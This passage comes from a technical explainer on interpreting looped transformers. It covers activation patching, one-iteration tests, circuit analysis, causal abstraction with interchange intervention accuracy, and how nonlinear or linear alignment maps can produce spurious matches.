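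Copying the high-level state from a different puzzle had a much larger effect. Over 250 pairs of puzzles, copying it at the last segment lowered the share of correct cells from 78.3% to 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree on about one cell in nine, or 11%, so this is roughly the score the network would get by writing out the other puzzle's solution. The patched network even changed digits given in the puzzle it was solving. Copying the low-level state lowered the share of correct cells by at most a few percentage points.

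This is similar to the different-cycle test on the walk, but here the output followed the donor's answer. When Rodrigues and Kang copied the high-level state at segment 4, the network had about eleven more segments to recover, and its low-level block received the correct puzzle at every update, but it got only 17.7% of cells correct. A method that looked for conflicts with the given digits and fixed them should have done much better. The high-level state seems to carry a nearly complete candidate solution that later segments adjust but rarely replace.

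On mazes, the donor's low-level state mattered more than its high-level state. Copying the low-level state lowered the share of mazes with a valid path from 92.0% by 43 to 56 points. Copying the high-level state did little until the last segment, where it lowered the share by 26 points. Setting the low-level state to zero in a single segment never lowered it by more than 4.5 points. The network could apparently rebuild a missing state from the maze, but it was much worse at correcting a wrong one. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the low-level state hardly mattered.

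### Restoring an intermediate entity

An experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, by damaging the input and then restoring one correct state to see whether the answer returns. Kohli and colleagues did this on their two-fact questions, such as "*Imagine*, performer, spouse". They corrupted the first two tokens so that the network could no longer find John Lennon. They then restored the correct state at the position of "performer", at one depth at a time, and measured how much of the correct final prediction came back.

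In an untied transformer, the intermediate entity becomes readable in shallow layers, and restoring the state there brought back the answer on familiar combinations of facts. In the looped transformer, restoring the state at any layer of the first iteration had an effect.

Unlike in the same-cycle test on the walk, the order of the tokens here shows that the restored state can't contain the answer, Yoko Ono. Each position in these networks can read only earlier positions, and "performer" comes before "spouse", so the state at "performer" can't depend on which relation comes next. It might still contain *Imagine* and "performer" as separate pieces of information that the network combines later, which might explain why restoring the state worked even at the first layers of the iteration. Patching with a different John Lennon song as the donor would be a useful further check, because the answer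 should then stay the same.

### States that no ordinary run would produce

Copying a vector from one run into another can create a combination of vectors that never occurs in a real run, even if each vector does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many intervention methods. An unusual state can activate parts of a network that ordinary inputs leave dormant, so a patch can give the expected answer through a computation the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that the effects of patching include interactions that grow with the distance between the original and the patched state.

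This problem particularly affects the different-cycle test on the permutation walk. The copied state reflects one cycle while every other position reflects another, a mixture that never occurred in training. The test's failure may therefore be due as much to how the network handles unfamiliar states as to what it normally computes.

As a control for disruption, Liang and colleagues took their network without input injection and copied in the state at the twelfth relation's position from a donor run that had reached the same entity by a different route. If only the entity mattered, the next prediction shouldn't change. Without a patch, the correct next entity had an average probability of 0.745. The donor with the same entity lowered this to 0.344, and a donor with a different entity lowered it to 0.038. More than half of the drop with a different entity therefore came from something other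 than the entity. The state may also carry information about the earlier part of the chain, or about how recently the network computed the entity.

In the same network, Liang and colleagues found that a transplant's success depended on when they took the state. They copied an entity's state to a later position, where the receiver's next relation should apply to it. When they took the state just after the network had computed the entity, the predicted next entity had a probability of 0.650. When they took it five iterations later, the probability was 0.038, even though the output layer still read the correct entity from the old state in 96.9% of cases. Adding the average difference between new and old states brought the probability back up to 0.698. A transplant may therefore fail only because the experimenter copied the state too late, and a probe or a logit lens wouldn't reveal the problem.

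*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting a prompt can lead to different conclusions about the same network, and it gives tentative evidence that some push the network into abnormal states. Replacing a token with another of the same kind, such as a different start node, is usually safer than adding noise, because the corrupted prompt is still a valid question.

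The experimenter also has to choose carefully which positions to copy. Copying too few can transfer only part of a variable, as with the two-digit answers on the walk, and copying too many can also transfer the donor's graph. One way to choose is to resample positions one at a time, find those that affect the answer at each iteration, and then copy more of them until the donor's value takes effect. The experimenter should choose positions on one set of prompts and report results on another, because trying many combinations will eventually produce the predicted answer by chance.

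## Does the shared block apply the same update every time?

The most direct way to check that an iteration updates the variables as the algorithm would is a one-iteration test:

1. Run the network up to some iteration and decode the algorithm's variables from the hidden state.
2. Apply the algorithm's step to the decoded values with ordinary code.
3. Run the block once more and decode the variables again.
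4. Compare the two results.

With $D$ as the decoder and $S$ as the algorithm's step, the network passes at a state $h$ if

$$D(F(h)) = S(D(h)).$$

On the permutation walk, suppose the decoder reads node 6 with two hops left, and the arrow from 6 leads to 2. After one more iteration, it should read node 2 with one hop left. If it reads node 9 with no hops left, it should read the same after the next iteration.

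Decoder errors lower the network's measured agreement with the rule. If a decoder is right 95% of the time and its errors before and after the iteration are independent, a network that always follows the rule will still fail about 10% of the comparisons. Scoring rival rules, such as "stay" and "move two hops", on the same states also helps, because a network that matches one rule 60% of the time may be following another the rest of the time.

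This test also needs states whose value differs from what an ordinary run would have at that point, because on ordinary runs alone, a block with input injection could pass by computing each node from scratch. The experimenter can get such states by running extra iterations, copying a state from another run, or writing in a new value. Liang and colleagues' transplants between chains of relations were a test of this kind, and their network passed it for one iteration at a time.

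### What equal weights guarantee

Without an iteration embedding, sharing weights guarantees only that the same hidden state on the same input always leads to the same next state. An attention head shows how different states can lead to different operations. Its output at one position is a weighted sum,

$$z = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the content that position $j$ offers (its "value") and $\alpha_j$ is how strongly the head attends to position $j$. The list of weights $\alpha_j$ is the attention pattern, and the head computes it partly from the hidden state at the position that is reading. When that state changes, the same head with the same weights can read a different arrow of the cycle.

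The hand-built computer of Giannou and colleagues can apply different updates with the same weights because its hidden state includes a program counter that marks the next line of code to execute. *Tying the Loop* (2026) describes looped networks that add a small, separate correction to the shared weights at each iteration. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) notes that even without such corrections, a shared module can take on distinct roles when it updates different parts of the state.

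Some evidence suggests that the operation repeats in large models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used 1,000 text prompts to estimate how a later state responds on average to small changes in an earlier one. In Huginn, the estimates for the layers leading up to the ends of iterations 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when the two were misaligned by one iteration. In Ouro, the corresponding estimates had an average similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs. The pattern disappeared when the researchers instead measured effects on Ouro's final output. Layers with the same weights then had a similarity of 0.676, slightly less than the 0.711 for all pairs of layers.

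These averages are a weak test of whether each iteration performs the same step. A block that makes one hop on some prompts and two on others could have the same average response at every iteration. Like other comparisons between iterations, the averages would also match once the state had stopped changing.

### One hop or two

Wu and colleagues directly tested whether the hidden state determines what a fixed block does next. They trained networks with a two-layer block on walks of one to eight hops, with a loss on the final answer only. Twelve networks ran for eight iterations and five ran for six, and within each group only the random seed differed. They applied the output layer after every iteration of an eight-hop walk and recorded the most common prediction over 5,120 questions.

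Among the eight-iteration networks, five moved one hop per iteration, and two moved two hops per iteration until they reached the answer and stayed there. The other five had less regular patterns, and one of these had moved only one node by iteration 5 and then jumped seven at once. The difference between one-hop and two-hop steps was therefore mostly between training runs, not between walks in one network. In one six-iteration network, however, the most common prediction moved two hops in each of iterations 2 and 3, then one hop in each of the last three.

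Wu and colleagues used this mixed network for their main experiment. They froze its weights, let it run its six iterations on an eight-hop question, and trained a small map $J$ to change the hidden state before a seventh iteration, so that the network computed $F(J(h^{(6)}))$ instead of $F(h^{(6)})$. The map is linear apart from a constant shift, has about 25,000 parameters, and acts on the vector at each input position separately. They trained one version to make the seventh iteration output the node one hop past the answer, and another to make it output the node two hops past.

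On new graphs, an ordinary seventh iteration without a map moved one hop past the answer for 48.2% of questions, so the block did not follow a single rule at the end of the walk. With the one-hop map, the network moved one hop for 99.6% of questions. With the two-hop map, it moved two hops for 98.2%. The same weights can therefore carry out either move, depending on the state that enters the block.

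#### How the block switches

To find out how the changed state has this effect, Wu and colleagues patched attention patterns separately from head outputs, as in their experiment with two different graphs. Suppose run 1 has pattern $\alpha_1$ and values $V_1$, and run 2 has $\alpha_2$ and $V_2$. Patching run 1's head output into run 2 gives $\alpha_1 V_1$, which includes the content run 1 retrieved. Patching only the pattern gives $\alpha_1 V_2$, so run 2 attends to the same positions as run 1 but retrieves its own content.

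They then ran the one-hop and two-hop maps on the same input and swapped the attention patterns in the block's second layer between the two runs, without changing either run's values. The table gives averages over three networks, which the researchers chose because they showed both kinds of movement.

| Patch | Answer counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop patterns into the one-hop run | Two hops | 0.1% | 65.9% |
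| One-hop patterns into the two-hop run | One hop | 0.5% | 78.5% |

In the mixed network alone, the shares after patching were lower, at 45.4% and 60.9%. The attention patterns account for much, but not all, of the difference between the two moves.

Wu and colleagues found a cleaner effect in Ouro-2.6B, which they fine-tuned to answer who holds a letter after it has been passed on one to four times. The fine-tuned model answered none of 256 eight-pass questions correctly. Applying a learned map before iterations 2 to 4 raised this to 251. When they copied only the attention patterns of sixteen heads in the last iteration from the run with the map to the run without it, the model answered 248 correctly. Copying only the values gave no correct answers.

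These patches show that the block's answer depends on where its heads attend, but they are weaker evidence that the attention pattern selects which operation the block applies. On a single graph, the pattern that leads to the two-hop answer may already pick out the record containing that answer. The patch may therefore transfer the result of the donor's finished search rather than make the block search differently.

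### Does the learned map do the computing?

A map trained on the right answers might do the computation itself, in which case we would learn little about the block from the experiment. Wu and colleagues reply that the map selects among moves the block has already learned. They point out that the map handles each position separately, so it can't look up an arrow listed at another position, and that it worked on graphs that neither the network nor the map was trained on.

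When they applied a map before each of two extra iterations, the network reached the right node in 78.9% of cases. When they applied the output layer just after the second map, before the block ran, it gave the right node in only 0.7%. Separately, they turned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, into a looped network by running all its layers repeatedly. They adapted it to carry out up to four updates on tasks such as doubling a number, then trained a map for up to eight updates. The table shows accuracy on requests for five to eight updates. Every run had the same first four iterations.

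| After the fourth iteration | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Map and block, four more times | 89.7% |
| Block only, four more times | 28.6% |
| Map only, four more times | 31.3% |
| Stop | 25.6% |

Neither the map nor the block could continue the computation alone, so it is unlikely that the map does everything, but the two may still divide the work. After six iterations of a walk, the state at the answer position may already contain the next node or two, and the map may only make them easier for the block to pass on. Both tests of the map without the block used a map trained to work with the block. A stricter control would train a map of the same size to feed the output layer directly. If it found the next node just as well, the extra iteration would not need to look anything up.

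#### Changing what the block has learned

The strongest support for the reply comes from changing the block's training while keeping the map's design fixed. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-iteration networks on eight-hop questions. The networks in each pair had the same starting weights and training examples. One had a loss only on the final answer, while the other also had a loss after each earlier iteration, which rewarded it for giving the node at hop 1 after iteration 1, the node at hop 2 after iteration 2, and so on. They then ran a ninth iteration, with and without maps trained for particular moves.

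| Training loss | Map before the ninth iteration | Stays | Moves one hop | Moves two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Every iteration | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Final answer only | One for each move | 100% | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every iteration | One for each move | 100% | 100% | 13.2% |

The rows without a map test one iteration from a state that training never continued from. Both networks in each pair could answer the question, but they apply different rules once they have the answer. Networks trained with a loss only on the final answer stay where they are, while those trained with a loss at every iteration follow the next arrow. The second group has learned a step without a stopping condition, and a check limited to the first eight iterations would not have revealed this.

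The rows with maps show that the same kind of map can't induce every move in every network. In all five pairs, the two-hop map worked better when the block had been trained on the final answer alone. If the map supplied the computation, its success should depend much less on how the block was trained. Wu and colleagues caution that a low score applies only to this type of map and training procedure, so some other change to the state might still produce two hops.

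#### Repeated use

A step also has to work on its own output. Wu and colleagues reused their one-hop and two-hop maps on the mixed network without further training, applying them once before each extra iteration. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the network reached the correct node. With ten nodes, guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

| Extra iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
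|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop map each time | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Two-hop map each time | 98.0% | 68.1% | 23.4% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

Control was close to perfect for one iteration and gone after four or five. The order of the hops also mattered. One hop followed by two gave the right node in 65.3% of cases, while two followed by one gave it in 74.5%, although both should end three hops ahead. If each iteration had left a state that represented the current node in the usual format, neither the order nor the number of repetitions should have mattered much.

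The other six-iteration networks fit the idea that the map selects moves the block already makes. Three of them move two hops at a time. In those three, applying the two-hop map twice gave the right node in 85% to 98% of cases, while applying the one-hop map twice did so in 18% to 23%.

A map trained for repeated use can still fail when it runs for more iterations than it was trained for. On walks around eight nodes, maps that Wu and colleagues had trained to keep the walk going for 16 iterations gave the right node 97.4% of the time in iterations 9 to 16, but only 35.1% of the time in iterations 17 to 32. One successful iteration from an unusual state is therefore weak evidence that a long chain of iterations will succeed. The one-iteration test should also start from states produced by the network's own earlier updates.

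### Reading the update from the weights

The tests so far examine only the block's inputs and outputs. In small networks, researchers can sometimes identify the few weights that compute the update and work out from them what the update is. Such a set of weights, or of larger parts such as attention heads, is called a circuit.

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) did this for shortest paths in *MINAR*. They used a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each node and updates it using the vectors of the node's neighbours. The network has two layers, which training should turn into two rounds of Bellman–Ford. Taking the minimum over neighbours is built into the layers, so the network only had to learn to add an edge's length to a neighbour's distance. A penalty on large weights pushed the network toward using few weights.

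To find the circuit, He and colleagues scored each connection between two neurons. They ran the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy with all edge lengths set to zero and the source's marking reversed. The score estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried its signal from the corrupted run. They calculated it by multiplying the difference between the connection's signals in the two runs by the gradient of the output error, which avoids a separate patching run for every connection. They then joined high-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output.

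The resulting circuit had 10 of the network's 18,240 connections and was the same minimal circuit that earlier theory had predicted. Test error, measured relative to the true distances, was 0.0578 for the full network, 0.0545 for the circuit alone, and about 21,871 for the network without the circuit. The test graphs had up to 200 nodes, while the training graphs had at most six. These results are much more direct evidence about the update than a probe could give. The network isn't looped, because its two layers have separate weights, but each layer has to perform the same operation. Layers can therefore perform the same operation without having equal weights. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal operations.

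He and colleagues also trained a network to predict both shortest distances and whether each node is reachable from the source. The standard algorithm for reachability is breadth-first search, which marks the source and then repeatedly marks the neighbours of marked nodes. The network got every reachability question in the test set right without running a separate search. Its reachability score was a negative multiple of its internal distance plus a constant, so nodes at a very large distance counted as unreachable.

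The one-iteration test would have missed this. After each round of Bellman–Ford, the nodes with a finite distance are exactly the ones that breadth-first search would have marked, so a decoder for "marked" would agree with the search at every round. Reading the circuit showed that the network updates only the distances and derives the marks from them.

#### A circuit inside a loop

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed a looped transformer. The network receives a list of equations, such as $x_7 = 20$, $x_{42} = 2$ and $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, and must find the value of every variable, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The intended algorithm first fills in the variables whose values are given, then repeatedly fills in those that depend only on variables already filled in.

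Altabaa and colleagues forced the network toward this algorithm in two ways. They added a loss after every iteration $t$ on all variables that the algorithm could have computed within $t$ steps. They also made the state discrete. After each iteration, the network chooses the most likely symbol at every position for each of four fields: token type, variable name, operation and value. It then discards the rest of the hidden state and builds a new one from the symbols. The decoder of the one-iteration test is therefore part of the network. Only these fields pass from one iteration to the next, so a hidden counter or gradual drift in the state cannot build up.

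The circuit they found has three parts, all at the position on the right-hand side of an equation where the result belongs:

- Attention heads in the first layer copy the names of the variables on the left-hand side.
- Attention heads in the second layer use those names to find the earlier equations that define the variables, and fetch their values.
- The second layer's feed-forward part adds the values modulo 23.

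To identify the heads, Altabaa and colleagues appended an equation with three variables to each input and changed one variable at a time. They measured how much each head's output varied relative to its size. In the first layer, heads 4 and 8 responded to the name of the first variable, heads 5 and 12 to the second, and four others to the third. The second layer had similar groups that responded when the variables' values changed but their names stayed the same. To study the addition, they ran all combinations of three values from 0 to 22. The signals that grew through the feed-forward part were waves of the form $\cos(2\pi a(x+y+z)/23)$, which depend only on the sum and repeat every 23, as arithmetic modulo 23 requires.

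This fully describes one step, in which the network finds the operands, fetches their values and adds them. The description doesn't depend on the size of the graph, which fits the network's success on graphs with 128 variables after training on at most 32. But the researchers chose the best of several training runs, which solved 99.98% of the larger problems, and they analysed only addition and only the right-hand side. The evidence for what the heads do comes from how their outputs respond to changed inputs and from the structure of their weights. Replacing a head's output at a chosen iteration would test more directly whether the network needs it there.

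### Why a weight edit can't show when something happens

In an untied transformer, the layer that contains a weight also says when the network uses it. In a looped transformer, the same weight acts at every iteration. If an experimenter changes the block's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$, the network computes

$$h^{(t)} = F_{\theta+\Delta}(h^{(t-1)})$$

for every $t$. Deleting the heads that fetch operands in Altabaa and colleagues' network would remove them from all iterations at once. The answer would almost certainly be wrong, and the experimenter would not learn whether the network needed those heads at iteration 2, at iteration 5 or throughout.

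Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in their looped transformers. They used gradients to select the feed-forward weights that mattered most during a chosen range of iterations, then perturbed them. The damage grew steadily from one iteration to the next and was no greater inside the range than outside, which suggests that the weights were not specific to that range. The growth is unsurprising, because each iteration adds its own error to the errors it receives. In principle, a shared weight could still matter at only some iterations, if the states at the others never activate it.

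Gradients can separate the iterations even though the weights can't. If we imagine that each iteration has its own copy $\theta_t$ of the weights, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_t}.$$

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a decomposition of this kind to trace the influence of training examples. A standard method gives each example a single score for its effect on the network, and this one splits that score into one number per iteration. These numbers can show at which iterations an example shaped the computation, but they are computed from gradients, which only estimate the effect of small changes.

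Testing when an operation happens therefore requires an intervention on the activations, the vectors that the network computes during a run, because these differ between iterations. An experimenter can replace one head's output at iteration 5 alone, without changing its weights. Running the edited block for one iteration and the original block for all the others also isolates a single iteration. On a task with a known trace, the experimenter can then use the algorithm to predict which values should be wrong afterwards. If a head fetches operands at every iteration, disabling it at iteration 5 should spoil the values due at that iteration and any later ones that depend on them, but not values computed earlier.

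## Does passing a causal test prove that the network runs the algorithm?

Most of the interventions described so far change one variable and check one prediction. Causal abstraction applies the same kind of edit to a whole algorithm and scores how well the network matches it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues set out the procedure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021):

1. Write the algorithm as a graph of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from the ones before it.
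2. Assign each variable to a part of the network's hidden state. This assignment is the alignment.
3. Make interchange interventions. Copy a variable's value from a donor run into a receiver run of the algorithm, copy the aligned part of the hidden state between the same two runs of the network, and compare the two answers.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers. One possible algorithm adds the first two and then adds the third. If the receiver's input is 1, 2, 3 and the donor's is 4, 5, 6, replacing the receiver's partial sum with the donor's makes the algorithm answer 9 + 3 = 12. A network that stores the partial sum in the aligned part of its state should also answer 12 when that part is swapped, although the correct answers for the two inputs are 6 and 15.

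Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps on which the two answers agree. For a set $P$ of receiver–donor pairs $(r,d)$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(r,d)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{d\to r} = A_{d\to r}\big],$$

where $N_{d\to r}$ is the patched network's answer, $A_{d\to r}$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

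### A count on the shortest-path graph

The receiver is the five-edge graph from earlier. After round 2, Bellman–Ford's estimates for A, B, C and D are 3, 1, 5 and ∞. The swap replaces the estimate for C with a donor's, and the test compares the final distance to D, which is normally 7.

The four donors are copies of this graph in which the edge S→A has length 2, 4, 6 or 8. In all of them C→D has length 10 instead of 3, so a donor's own answer (13 or 14) is easy to recognise. A donor's estimate for C after round 2 is the length of S→A plus 1.

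If the copied estimate is 3, Bellman–Ford keeps it in round 3 because the route through A has length 4, and D ends at 3 + 3 = 6. If the copied estimate is 5 or more, round 3 replaces it with 4, and D ends at 4 + 3 = 7. The table compares these answers with those of two imaginary networks, one that never uses the copied value and one that uses it but never corrects it.

| Copied estimate for C | Bellman–Ford | Never uses it | Never corrects it |
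|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| IIA | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A network that doesn't use the variable scores 0.75, because three of the four swaps don't change the algorithm's answer. If the experimenter counted only the fourth swap, that network's score would fall to 0, but the other network's would rise to 1. The experimenter should therefore score swaps that change the answer separately from swaps that don't.

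The same four swaps provide no evidence for Dijkstra's algorithm. After two steps, the algorithm's estimate for C is still ∞ in the receiver and in every donor, so it predicts 7 for every swap. A network that never uses this estimate would therefore score a perfect 1. Testing Dijkstra's algorithm requires a swap that changes its prediction, such as replacing the estimate for A.

### Learning where a variable is

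So far we have assumed that the alignment can give each variable its own numbers in the hidden state. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network for which this assumption fails. The network answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20°, and the network answers "true" if the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8.

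Suppose the receiver's inputs are 0 and 1, which gives the state (−0.34, 0.94), and the donor's are 1 and 1, which gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the receiver's first input with the donor's should make the algorithm answer "true". Copying the first number of the donor's state into the receiver's gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first number and rotate back, the state becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the network answers "true". The network stores each input along its own direction in the state, and each direction involves both numbers.

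Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. Let $R$ be a matrix with $k$ perpendicular rows of length 1. The edit

$$h' = h_r + R^{\top}R\,(h_d - h_r)$$

replaces the receiver's state with the donor's inside a $k$-dimensional subspace and leaves the rest alone. The experimenter freezes the network, runs many patched pairs and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the patched network's answers match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The final score comes from pairs that played no part in the fitting. Like a probe, the method learns from labels that the experimenter supplies, and it can succeed for the wrong reasons.

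Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on two tasks. In one, the network received four objects and had to decide whether "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same" were both true or both false. The aligned subspaces stored the results of the two comparisons. In the other, the network had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm first works out whether one word implies the other, but the aligned subspace contained the identities of the two words, with no separate record of how they are related. Swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation, so IIA can be 100% in either case. In a looped transformer, the same mistake would make a step look finished an iteration too early, when the state contained only the step's inputs.

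### One copy of each variable per step

A looped transformer needs one more adjustment: unrolling both the algorithm's loop and the network's, because the algorithm's graph must usually run in one direction, from inputs to outputs. In Bellman–Ford, the estimate for C becomes five variables, one for the starting table and one for each of the four rounds. The network becomes a chain of states $h^{(0)}, h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(T)}$. If the network completes $p$ rounds per iteration, the estimate after round $pt$ should be encoded in a subspace of $h^{(t)}$.

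The theory also allows graphs with cycles. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues reduce bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, to a cyclic graph in which any sorted list is a solution. This graph describes the result of sorting but not the order of the steps, so it is too coarse to test individual iterations.

Unrolling is simplest when the hidden state is the only link between iterations, as in the looped model of *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026). With input injection, the network may repair a swapped or erased value. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports this kind of repair in a looped language model. When the researchers wrote new content into the state at the second iteration only, later iterations recomputed the original content from the prompt and partly restored the original answer.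 Bellman–Ford also repairs swapped values, but only when the copied estimate is too large. A network that returns to 7 after receiving an estimate of 3 therefore does not match the algorithm.

Shared weights allow a stricter test. If the block applies the same update each time, the same subspace should hold the estimate for C after every iteration, so an experimenter can learn the map $R$ at one iteration and apply it unchanged at the others. Learning a new map for each iteration makes it easier to find a spurious match. A single map can still fail on a network that runs the algorithm but stores the variable differently at different iterations.

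### Any algorithm, any network

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA on all variables would mean that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions, and *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the alignment on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction. The experimenter also chooses the map to make the score high, which is a deeper problem that testing more pairs would not solve.

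Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. Replace the rotation with any invertible function, which may bend and fold the state in arbitrary ways. Then any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always lead to different hidden states, at every layer.
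- At every layer, some hidden state exists that would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable a place, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A network can pass a causal test without computing the algorithm's variables. When the hidden state identifies the input, a patched state can identify both the receiver and the donor. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, sending each combination of receiver and donor to a state that produces the answer the algorithm would give.

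The proof shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. Their experiments tested whether training can find such a map, using a small invertible neural network. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, this map reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. On the trained network, linear maps scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the variables were. This difference disappeared with the more flexible neural network map.

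They then used language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. The flexible map scored 100% on models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had failed to learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance on the task much more closely.

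Several of the networks couldn't solve the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so a perfect alignment may be possible under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. However, the map never scored above about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes everything else in one step, probably because the map was too small. It also scored poorly when the names in the test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

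Some variables probably need a nonlinear map, as "black" and "white" did in the Othello network. But if a linear map fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the experimenter can't easily tell whether the network encoded the variable nonlinearly or the map computed it.

### Patches that open a second route

A linear map can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using two directions in a network's state. The state's value along the first direction differs between the two runs, but no later computation uses it. Changing the value along the second direction can change the answer, but that value is the same in both runs, so it has no effect in ordinary use.

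Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, one for each direction, with the receiver at (−1, 0) and the donor at (1, 0). Patching either number alone has no effect on the answer. But patching along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$h' = h_r + \big(v \cdot (h_d - h_r)\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1).$$

The second number has moved from 0 to 1, a value it had in neither run, and the answer may change just as the algorithm predicts. A search that rewards the right answer will tend to select this diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a language model that was completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Distributed alignment search picked out a single direction in one layer that seemed to store the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They don't reject subspace patching. On the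 same task they also found a direction that held up under further checks, and they argue that the state passed from layer to layer is less prone to the illusion than the activations inside a feed-forward layer.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the diagnosis. A network may write a real variable along a direction that later layers read only in part. If the receiver were at (−1, −1) and the donor at (1, 1), the network would store the variable along the diagonal, even if later layers read only the second number. So including an unread component doesn't by itself make a patch wrong. The two examples differ in whether the second number varies between ordinary runs, which the experimenter can check without patching. If it doesn't vary, the patch probably created the effect rather than revealing it.

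### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a wider class of false alignments, in which neither direction has to be inactive. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and another steers the answer. The network may use both, but for unrelated purposes. An invertible linear map can join them, because it may read the difference between donor and receiver along one direction $a$ and write it along another direction $b$:

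$$h' = h_r + \big(a \cdot (h_d - h_r)\big)\,b.$$

If the map is a rotation, $a$ and $b$ must be the same, so a false match requires a compromise like the diagonal above. A general linear map lets them differ and can also amplify what it reads.

Suppose a language model chooses "is" or "are" correctly, and we add a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The neuron doesn't change the model's outputs. But a map can read the neuron and write to the direction that controls "is" and "are", and the model then passes the test for the false rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. Sutter and colleagues trained a map for this rule in a language model without any added neuron, and the map strongly affected the verb.

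An invertible linear map will provably always find such a match if the inputs form two clusters far enough apart along the one direction and the ordinary states aren't too close to the point where the steering direction changes the answer. Rotations can also give misleading matches, but under stricter conditions. In one smaller model, GPT2-medium, the rotation did as well as the more flexible linear map on the rule about men and women.

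#### The carried one

The second case is harder to dismiss because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, you add the units, 7 + 4 = 11, write down the 1 and carry a 1 to the tens. The sum 18 + 11 needs no carry. If a model stores the carry as a variable, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, gets more than 99% of such sums right. Earlier work had failed to align the carry with a rotation. Sutter and colleagues used a map that is only slightly more flexible, a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two of the resulting coordinates. It matched the algorithm well on sums that it had not trained on. They then made three checks at layer 20, where the alignment worked best:

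- They removed the two-dimensional subspace from the state. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and 99.12% on average when they removed random subspaces of the same size.
- They trained the same kind of map to make a change in the carry shift the answer by $n$ instead of 10. It worked for every $n$ from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%.
- They moved states to points all over the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other diagonal.

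The middle check is the most damaging, because no sensible method of addition adds 7 to the total when the units carry. The map must have been linking a signal about the carry to an unrelated ability to shift the answer. The removal test is weaker, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of picture looked different for the grammar rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, where the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own answers. The model could still have a carry variable that it stores nonlinearly.

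### Making a high score harder to get

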